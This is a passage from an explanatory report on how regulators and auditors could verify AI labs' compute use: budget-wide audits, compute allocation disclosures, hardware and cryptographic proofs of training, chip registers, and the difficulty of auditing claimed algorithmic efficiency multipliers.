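European regulators face a further obstacle because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. To demand records from those providers, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that labs could instead voluntarily ask their providers for data to prove their compliance. That could work well for a lab that wants to confirm an honest figure, but a lab with something to hide could leave out a provider.

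### Auditing the whole budget

An audit of a company's whole compute budget starts with all its chips instead of one model. It assigns every chip-hour to training, experiments, serving customers or idle time, and these categories have to add up to the total.

This makes the earlier falsification harder. Over 52 days, a lab with 100,000 chips has 125 million chip-hours. The declared run used 25 million, but the lab reports only a quarter of that. An auditor who checks only that run doesn't see the other 18.75 million chip-hours. If the audit covers the whole budget, the lab has to assign them to another category, which then grows by 15% of the lab's total compute. If the lab claims it used them to serve customers, the auditor can look for the matching requests and revenue. If it claims the chips were idle, the electricity bill should be lower.

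Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see did what the company claims and that the company isn't using other chips the auditor can't see. The second task is the general form of the problem of undeclared runs. Perfect logs from 100,000 chips would not reveal another 20,000 that the company rents under a subsidiary's name. A budget audit therefore also needs purchase records, leases and cloud contracts, and estimates from public data can provide an independent check on the total.

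Lifland, who works with the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development depends on this kind of audit, even if the plan doesn't mention compute. For instance, a company could promise not to use its newest model for research, then do so on chips that nobody monitors. He also argues for slowing research along with training, because methods that improve while training is postponed could cause a sudden jump in capability at the next run. Auditing the whole compute budget, rather than that run alone, would at least show how much compute went into research.

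Auditing a single training run suits a legal threshold, because the regulator needs a FLOP total for one model and this kind of audit gives a more precise figure. A budget audit suits a promise to slow down, because the regulator needs to know how the company divides its compute, and a rough answer may be enough. The budget audit is much more intrusive, since the auditor has to learn something about every large project in the company.

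Auditors can save effort by starting with the largest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors pick out the jobs using the most compute and check whether they are for research into more capable AI. This works well for finding a big training run but less well for finding research, which can consist of thousands of small experiments.

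### Disclosures every two weeks

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would give auditors the kind of access a trusted employee has. They would check, for example, that computing the company describes as serving outside customers is actually used for that. The group thought whistleblower interviews and legal protections might be enough without auditors if the government imposed harsh penalties for false figures.

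In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a more detailed plan, with four steps for a company to produce "verified compute allocation disclosures."

The company first builds a database of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also includes its code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) it started. The entry for a model serving customers includes the number of tokens and whether the results are used in training. The company keeps transcripts too, unless it has promised the customer not to.

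The company then sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. The most important category is capabilities research and development (R&D), which covers training more capable models, producing data for them and experimenting with better methods. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category's boundary precisely. They think this is acceptable as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work classified as something else.

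In one made-up example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and another 2% for serving customers in ways that feed back into training. Serving customers in the ordinary way takes 19%, idle chips account for 7%, and misuse filters and other R&D take 4% each. In a second version, where the company has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% in all and serving customers takes 51%.

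These are shares of chip-hours, not FLOP. Because companies use many types of chip, the database converts them into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and the company publishes its conversion ratios. Counting chip-hours avoids most arguments about utilisation, but it means the published percentages can't show whether a particular model crossed 10^25 FLOP. An auditor would have to examine the individual jobs to determine that.

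In the third step, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its methods, estimates its error rate and lists discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it counted as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the true share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%, though repeated sampling would raise the chance of including one over the year. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description.

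The last step is for an outside auditor to check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want false statements to have legal consequences. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or require them under a dedicated law with serious penalties. They acknowledge that executives might still lie or be misled by employees. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them internally first, which may be one of the scheme's most useful effects.

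### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade verification. They estimate that auditing measures beyond the four steps above could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, assuming companies let auditors carry them out.

This estimate is for a proposed system and does not come from a trial in which one team tried to cheat and another tried to catch it. Lucid Computing cites an assessment by the organisation Amodo that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of AI verification. In a blog post introducing the plan, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

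With a 6% error, the disclosure would be good evidence that a company had slowed down a great deal but poor evidence that it had kept to an exact limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be spending 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but less than a third of the 66% in their example without a slowdown.

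The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a more conditional slowdown, in which companies would shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research passed a specified danger threshold. A disclosure with this margin of error could probably also confirm a large shift of this kind.

A 6% error could hide a large undeclared run. In a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 52 days, enough to cross the European threshold. The same percentage error could hide a larger run at a larger company.

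The same margin would matter for verifying Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run. The published percentages would not show such a delay, because they combine pretraining with other capabilities research. An auditor with access to the database could look for any job that occupied thousands of chips for weeks. At a company with 100,000 chips, a 6% error would allow about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to go undetected over six weeks, so the auditor could rule out a frontier-scale run but not a smaller one.

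Even that conclusion depends on the logs being genuine, and the company's own software writes them. Researchers are working on logs that a company can't alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, describes a method for proving that a computing cluster ran no undeclared jobs.

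## Can hardware or cryptographic proofs do the accounting?

Several designs would produce records of computing that a lab couldn't later change without an auditor noticing, but nobody has yet used one to check a frontier training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) stated that no technical method existed for checking labs' claims about their training.

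Most of the designs use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. A lab can therefore publish the hash of a secret file now, which cryptographers call a commitment. If the lab shows the file to an auditor a year later, the auditor can confirm that it hasn't changed.

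### Snapshots on the chip

Shavit (2023) proposed an early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. While a large model trains, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would take a snapshot of those weights and save a hash of it. Shavit's estimates assume about one snapshot per chip every ten days.

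The lab would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector would later read a hash of the model's weights from a chip and ask the lab for the transcript that led to them. Since the weights depend on everything earlier in training, Shavit thinks it would be very hard to fake a transcript that produces the same weights. The inspector could then work out the run's compute from the transcript.

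Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run when the limit is about 10^25 FLOP. With a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections would be enough. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from early in a run shows only a permitted amount of training.

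Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the world's computing capacity. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, monitoring for runs of that size would require about 11 times as many inspections after two years.

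In principle, this design supports all three kinds of claim: how many operations a run took, which model it produced, and that the registered chips did no other large run. Inspectors would have to trust the firmware and the company that signs it, and they would examine chips for tampering. Shavit presented it as a high-level design with unsolved problems. One is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no simple way to recognise training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Another is how to test a transcript without repeating the whole run.

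### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor can test a transcript by re-running randomly chosen segments. The auditor starts from one saved copy of the model, processes the same data and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Re-running 1% of the first example run would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about ten days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

An honest auditor who repeats a training run may still get a different result. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different types of chip split up the work differently and so add numbers in different orders. Over many training steps, the differences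 grow until the lab's model and the auditor's have clearly different weights.

Other researchers have shown that labs could forge a match if the auditor accepts an approximate one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get an exact match. Both sides calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results. A value almost exactly between two rounded numbers can still round differently on each side. If the lab's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The lab therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies its choices.

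Srivastava and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The lab's and the auditor's weights matched exactly with every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

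Their scheme also makes disputes easier to settle. Both sides hash their saved copies of the model and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the ones below it. If the hashes at the top differ, they can work down to the first copy on which they disagree. With 1,000 copies, this takes about ten comparisons. The auditor can then show a judge where the training went wrong, and the judge only has to repeat that part.

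The example model has 400 billion active parameters, about 3,400 times as many as GPT-2. Every frontier lab spreads training over many chips, a case that Srivastava and colleagues left to future work. Extra precision also slows training for labs that use 8-bit numbers to save time.

If the auditor has the same type of chip as the lab, both can instead fix the order of the additions. Peigné and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and training slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%.

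Re-running a training job can show that the declared data and code produced the declared model, and the number of operations can be calculated from that data and code. However, the lab has to trust the auditor with its data and weights, and re-running one job doesn't reveal whether the lab ran others.

### Confidential computing

Some current chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it while it runs. The chip can also use its own secret key to sign a statement about the software it loaded.

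*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using these features to certify what each chip did. For example, a certificate could confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. The paper also says secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might force the chip to issue a certificate for every job. The certificates would then support all three claims for the chips that issue them.

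A limited version of the certificates exists as open-source software, but the comprehensive version is still an outline. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, since all other methods involve inferring a chip's activity from outside it.

Everyone would have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the security of its keys. Srivastava and colleagues, whose own scheme doesn't use this hardware, warn that anyone relying on it to check training would lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracted the key from even one chip. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Peigné and colleagues estimate that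 new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

These weaknesses matter much more for an agreement between the United States and China than for a regulator checking a domestic company. A government might be able to interfere with chips designed or made on its territory. A domestic regulator, however, may well trust Nvidia more than it trusts the lab, and a statement signed by the chip would be better evidence than a log from the lab's own software.

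### Devices beside the chips

Separate devices can be simpler than AI chips and therefore easier to secure, and data centres could add some of them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy data travelling between machines, and sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If the chips draw more power than their declared jobs should need, or those jobs seem unusually slow, the lab may be running computations it has not declared.

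The most detailed plan for taps is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant for rival governments that trust none of each other's electronics. Taps on the links in and out of a group of AI servers would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting side. The lab would keep the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, and would also keep a list of the jobs it belonged to.

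The inspecting side could later pick hashes at random. The lab would then load the traffic matching those hashes into a small sealed computing room inside its data centre. There, at least three separate sets of computers would repeat the job: one trusted by the lab's side, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. A result could leave the room only if all the sets agreed. It would contain very little information, such as the hashes of any records that broke the rules.

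The number of records inspectors need to sample doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If they check 3,000 random records and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, whether the data centre has 1,000 chips or a million.

Within the monitored area, this system would support all three claims, because declared jobs would have to account for all the traffic. The parties wouldn't need a chip they both trust, but they would depend heavily on guards, cameras and cabling inspections. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

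Many of the parts are already on the market. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to capture the traffic on its stock exchange network. But nobody has built the full system and tested it by attacking it. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could find its mistakes.

Training is harder to monitor than serving customers. A model that answers questions may need only a few hundred chips, so taps placed around that group would record mostly text. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the enormous amounts of data moving inside it. Cankaya suggests sampling that data, but whether this works at the necessary speeds is still unknown.

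### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab could convince an auditor while keeping its model and data on its own computers. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. Peigné and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the 52-day example run on the same chips would take about 71,000 years.

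Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the lab prove how well its finished model predicts text. The lab commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. Such a proof could confirm a claim about a model's performance, but it doesn't establish how the lab trained the model or how much compute it used.

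Peigné and colleagues want to prove the training computation itself. Earlier systems replaced the chips' arithmetic with calculations on whole numbers, which are easier to prove but give slightly different results. Their design keeps the chips' own arithmetic, including rounding, and saves work by checking only a random sample of the calculations.

Before training, the lab writes a specification of one complete training step. It covers the model's layers, the number formats, the order of the data, the random seeds and the method for updating the weights. The lab publishes one hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, and keeps all three secret.

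During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, that is about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The lab publishes the hashes in a chain, where each link depends on the one before, so the lab can't later replace one without changing everything that follows. An auditor's tap also hashes the traffic between servers. The tap is essential because all the other records come from the lab. On existing clusters, a network card with signed software could replace the tap, but it would be less secure.

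Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and values the lab has to prove. The lab reloads the weights for a selected step, repeats the calculation and proves that the values match the published hashes and follow from the specification. If at least 1% of the values in a result are wrong, the chance that a check of 4,605 values finds no errors is about 10^-20.

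The system produces three types of proof. For the genesis proof, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the lab performs one training step on them from the starting weights. This ties the specification to what the chips do, but it doesn't show how long training lasted. In-training step proofs apply the same kind of check to random steps of the actual run, either during or after it.

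The ex-ante attestation does the accounting. Before training, the lab commits to a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Each step proof then carries a running total, which must stay within the limit. Suppose the example lab processes 16 million tokens per step. Each step adds:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7) = 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP

After 937,500 steps, the total is 3.6 × 10^25. If the lab had committed to a limit of 3 × 10^25, it couldn't produce a valid proof for any step after about the 781,000th.

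Total training compute depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of steps, and the auditor can check all three. The committed weights show the model's size, the inputs must belong to the committed dataset, and the network tap counts the rounds of communication between servers. Peigné and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Proving 500 to 1,000 random steps in full, to show that the lab otherwise followed its specification, would cost $7 million to $14 million.

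### How realistic is the estimate?

Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029. That is too late for the cap on capabilities work that Larsen and Dean discuss, which would start in January 2027. Peigné and colleagues estimate that verification would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, though their detailed breakdown gives about 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, and a mixed programme of mostly small proofs adds about 0.3%.

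Of the large items, the team measured only the slowdown from exact repeatability in real training, and only on eight chips. It rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Large runs usually also split single layers across the chips in a server, where the settings that made results repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The team expects special software to recover most of this loss, but nobody has written it yet, so 10% looks more like a target than an upper limit.

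The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step that computes how to change the model's parameters. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic. The proposed first goal is a proof for a model with a million parameters, 400,000 times smaller than the one in the example. Peigné and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the system.

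Auditors also need an open design for a tap that can handle at least 400 gigabits per second, and a reliable way to match the traffic it captures to the lab's calculations. The tap can't capture data moving between chips inside the same server. Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and auditors need a way to distinguish them from deliberate changes.

The design's biggest limitation for compute accounting may be its coverage. It applies to the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several sites. In the counting example, the European Commission counts 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which pretraining took 0.8 × 10^25. A flawless proof of the pretraining would certify only the smaller figure, which is below the European threshold, although the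 model's total is above it.

The table shows what each design could establish if it worked as intended.

| Design | Operations performed | Model produced | Nothing left out on monitored chips | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large runs | None; design only |
| Re-running segments | Yes | Yes | No | GPT-2, with 117 million parameters |
| Confidential computing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if chips certify every job | Limited open-source certificates |
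| Network taps with a sealed room | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for the full system |
| Proof of test results | No | Only its performance | No | Main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters |
| Proof of training | Yes, for dense pretraining | Yes, for dense pretraining | Only as far as traffic between servers shows it | Repeatable training on eight chips; no proof |

### Chips outside the system

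None of these proofs covers a chip that the auditor doesn't know about, so elaborate cryptography may not be worth the money if the most important question is whether a lab has such chips.

The best reply is that an inventory of chips can make the remaining gap small enough to accept. Shavit points out that only a few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, so a register could start at the factory. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips to confirm that the registered owners still have them. Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

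An incomplete inventory is still useful. Suppose it accounts for all but 2,000 of a lab's H100s. At 40% utilisation, those 2,000 chips could perform 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 52 days, a tenth of the example run, and would need about 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could then certify that any undeclared run was smaller than a stated size, though not that the lab did no other training.

The same approach gives less assurance when applied worldwide. If a register meant to cover 10 million H100s omits 1% of them, the 100,000 missing chips could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 52 days. Older chips make such gaps likely. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips that year.

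Future chips could instead need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, so a hidden cluster would eventually become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down legitimate data centres, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to look for hidden chips. These methods need no new technology and could start with relatively little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people knew about the chips and how loyal those people were.

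## Can an efficiency multiplier be audited?

To check a claim that a lab's methods have become three times as efficient, an auditor has to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed. Even a complete inventory of the lab's chips, with a proof for every job they performed, wouldn't provide that estimate, which depends heavily on the choice of older method and the scale of the comparison.

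### The gap between two curves

During pretraining, researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. To compare an old method with a new one, they train models of several sizes with each, plot every model's loss against the compute used to train it, and fit a curve to each method's results. Then they choose a loss and read off how much compute each method needs to reach it. The multiplier is the old method's compute divided by the new method's. If compute is on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the horizontal gap between the curves shows this ratio.

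The fitted curves usually have this form:

**loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)**

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are numbers that describe the method. A larger b means the loss falls faster as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments on the transformer and the older LSTM were described at the beginning, measured a b of 0.093 for transformers.

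Because b is so small, large differences in compute produce small differences in loss. Tripling efficiency lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only about 10%. A 1% error in measuring that part changes the multiplier by about 11%, so an auditor has to measure loss very precisely.

If both methods have the same b, their curves are parallel on logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted, and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b differs, the gap widens or narrows as compute grows, so a multiplier measured on small models can be badly wrong for large ones.

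### Gains that depend on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast methods improve. Based on more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Compounding makes that range very wide. Over ten years, halving every 14 months gives a total gain of about 380-fold, while halving every 5 months gives about 17 million-fold. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the period.

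Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its improvements with older alternatives, one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. A lab that measured its improvements one by one and multiplied the results could therefore overstate the total almost threefold without being dishonest.

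For small models, the total efficiency gain stayed below a factor of 100 even after the researchers added published estimates for the improvements they didn't test. Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only at larger scales. When the researchers extended their curves to 2023 compute levels, the change from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for a further factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements included, the total was 3,360.

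This reconstruction is uncertain. In an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice as high. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", but finds the main conclusion plausible because there was already some evidence that certain designs benefit more from scale than others.

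In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a model is large enough. They tested examples of both kinds on small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent advances gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

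In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes the limits of this study, which he co-wrote. The scaled-down model had about 165 million parameters, and the team kept the training data fixed and measured loss rather than what the model could do. Drawing on earlier literature, he estimates that the largest compute-dependent advances, above all the transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale.

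An auditor who tests only small models could confirm a claim about a compute-independent advance but wrongly reject a true claim about a compute-dependent one. A lab that wants to hide a compute-dependent advance could easily do so by proposing a small test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show why multiplying compute by efficiency can mislead. In the usual model, capability equals the quality of the algorithms, A, times training compute, T. The alternative is:

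capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 2, capability is 4. Raising A to 20 leaves capability at 4 because T is still the smaller number. But if the lab also raises T to 4, capability is 16, compared with 8 under the old algorithms. In this model, the same discovery doubles capability for a lab with more compute but has no effect for a lab with little.

Even a lab with complete records could honestly calculate two different multipliers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a lab that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Based on the curve for its 2025 methods, the lab would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model with those methods, so the multiplier is about 3.3. The lab could instead use its 2026 methods to train a smaller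 model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the multiplier is 2.5.

The first figure describes the model the lab built, so it suits a safety policy that depends on how advanced the model is. The second is better for predicting what the lab could achieve if its compute stopped growing, as it might under an agreement to slow down. Davidson guesses that AI companies use the first method and asks them to publish the data for both.

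### Two labs, two baselines

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency multiplier stays at 2 when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, but grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. A lab that changed only the scale of its models could therefore report either growth rate.

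Baselines cause a more practical problem when rival labs publish figures. Lab A trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and claims its method is three times as efficient as its previous one. Lab B used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and claims its method is twice as efficient as a public one. Multiplying compute by efficiency seems to put Lab B slightly ahead, with effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to Lab A's 1.08 × 10^26.

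These two totals aren't comparable because they describe runs with different methods. If Lab A's previous method was 1.5 times as efficient as the public one, its new method is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as efficient as the public one.

| Lab | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over the public method | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if its old method equalled the public one | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
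| A, if its old method was 1.5 times as efficient | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.5 | 1.62 × 10^26 |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Lab A would take the lead if its old method was just over 11% better than the public one. An auditor who confirmed both labs' training compute and multipliers still couldn't tell which lab was ahead without knowing how Lab A's old method compared with the public one. Lab A has a good reason to keep that comparison secret, since it would reveal how long the lab has had an advantage.

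Multiplying 3 by 1.5 is also correct only if both numbers refer to the same level of performance. If Lab A measured the 3 on a frontier model and the 1.5 on small models several years ago, the true multiplier could be far from 4.5. Comparing the new method directly with the public one would be better.

### What counts as the same performance?

Loss depends on the text used to measure it. If one lab tests its models on news articles and another on computer code, their losses aren't comparable. Loss per token, the usual measure, also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so an auditor comparing different labs' models would need to measure loss per byte instead.

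Improvements in labs' training data pose a harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, partly because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. They cite a study that claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for a new dataset, although most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of 3 of one another. The Epoch AI essay suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data.

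A lab could get a high multiplier by training on text that closely resembles the auditor's test. This is a real improvement if the test measures what the lab's customers want from the model. Otherwise, the multiplier will be much smaller for anything other than the test.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from compute that the lab has left out. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities while using about 3% of the compute. The multiplier appears to be more than 30 only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

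The counting rules discussed earlier affect the multiplier as well as the total. Suppose a lab used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 3.6 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, and the baseline method would have needed 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP to match its model. The lab's multiplier is 3 if the rule excludes synthetic data, but 1.5 if the rule includes it, because the compute counted doubles. Effective compute is the same in both cases, but excluding synthetic data gives the lab both a smaller total and a higher multiplier. An auditor has to use the same rule for both numbers.

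It can also be unclear whether a lab has saved operations or chip time. One of the three advances behind Sanderson and colleagues' gain of 3.5 is FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. Gundlach and colleagues say that it reduces time and energy without changing the number of operations. A lab that counts FlashAttention toward its multiplier may be measuring chip-hours instead of FLOP. If so, multiplying training compute by that figure doesn't give effective compute.

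Loss on ordinary text reflects very little of what labs do after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting web pages. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models also use more compute for each answer, so whether the change is an efficiency gain depends on how many questions they answer.

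An auditor could include gains made after pretraining by comparing methods on benchmark scores instead of loss. However, labs can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and a multiplier for programming problems may differ greatly from one for biology questions. There is also hardly any public data on post-training compute to use as a baseline. According to the Epoch AI essay, none of the estimates it collected fully captures post-training gains.

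### What labs have claimed

Dario Amodei, quoted by Josephson, has said that frontier companies regularly discover efficiency multipliers, many around 1.2, some around 2, and occasionally one around 10. Labs very rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check a particular figure.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote that the model improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times. It did not say what performance the comparison referred to, or whether the improvement was in training the model or running it.

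Meta made a similar claim in April 2026. The company said that, after rebuilding its methods over nine months, it could match the capabilities of its older model Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). *Life After Llama*, an article on the release of Meta's new model Muse Spark, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

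Meta's claim is more specific than OpenAI's because it includes a baseline, Maverick, which outsiders can download and test but can't retrain without Meta's data and code. Fortune reports that the new methods need a tenth of the compute to reach Maverick's level. That doesn't reveal how much compute Meta used for Muse Spark, which could have been as much as Maverick's or more if Muse Spark is much better. *Life After Llama* instead describes the claim as being about Muse Spark's own training.

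Published estimates for the whole industry provide little check on a single lab's claim. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three that nearly agree, including the 8-month halving time (a gain of about 2.8 times a year) and Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year. But the Epoch AI essay found published estimates and margins of error that together ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author's own 80% range is 2 to 50. Almost any claim a lab might make would fall within those ranges. The essay's author also admits that one of his earlier papers assumed all labs were equally efficient at any given time, which is what an auditor of one lab needs to find out.

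Labs have had trouble using these measurements in their own safety policies. Anthropic's former policy had one trigger for a fourfold increase in effective compute and another for six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Anthropic used calendar time for the second because it had no precise metric for such gains. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

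OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 and now assesses whether a new deployment could plausibly reach one of several levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's current policy still uses effective compute, but to illustrate what a doubled rate of progress would look like. The old triggers were useful inside the labs, since a rough estimate is enough to decide to run more tests. Outsiders would have found them much harder to enforce, because a lab could have chosen the measurement that kept it below the threshold.

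### What happens when others test the claims

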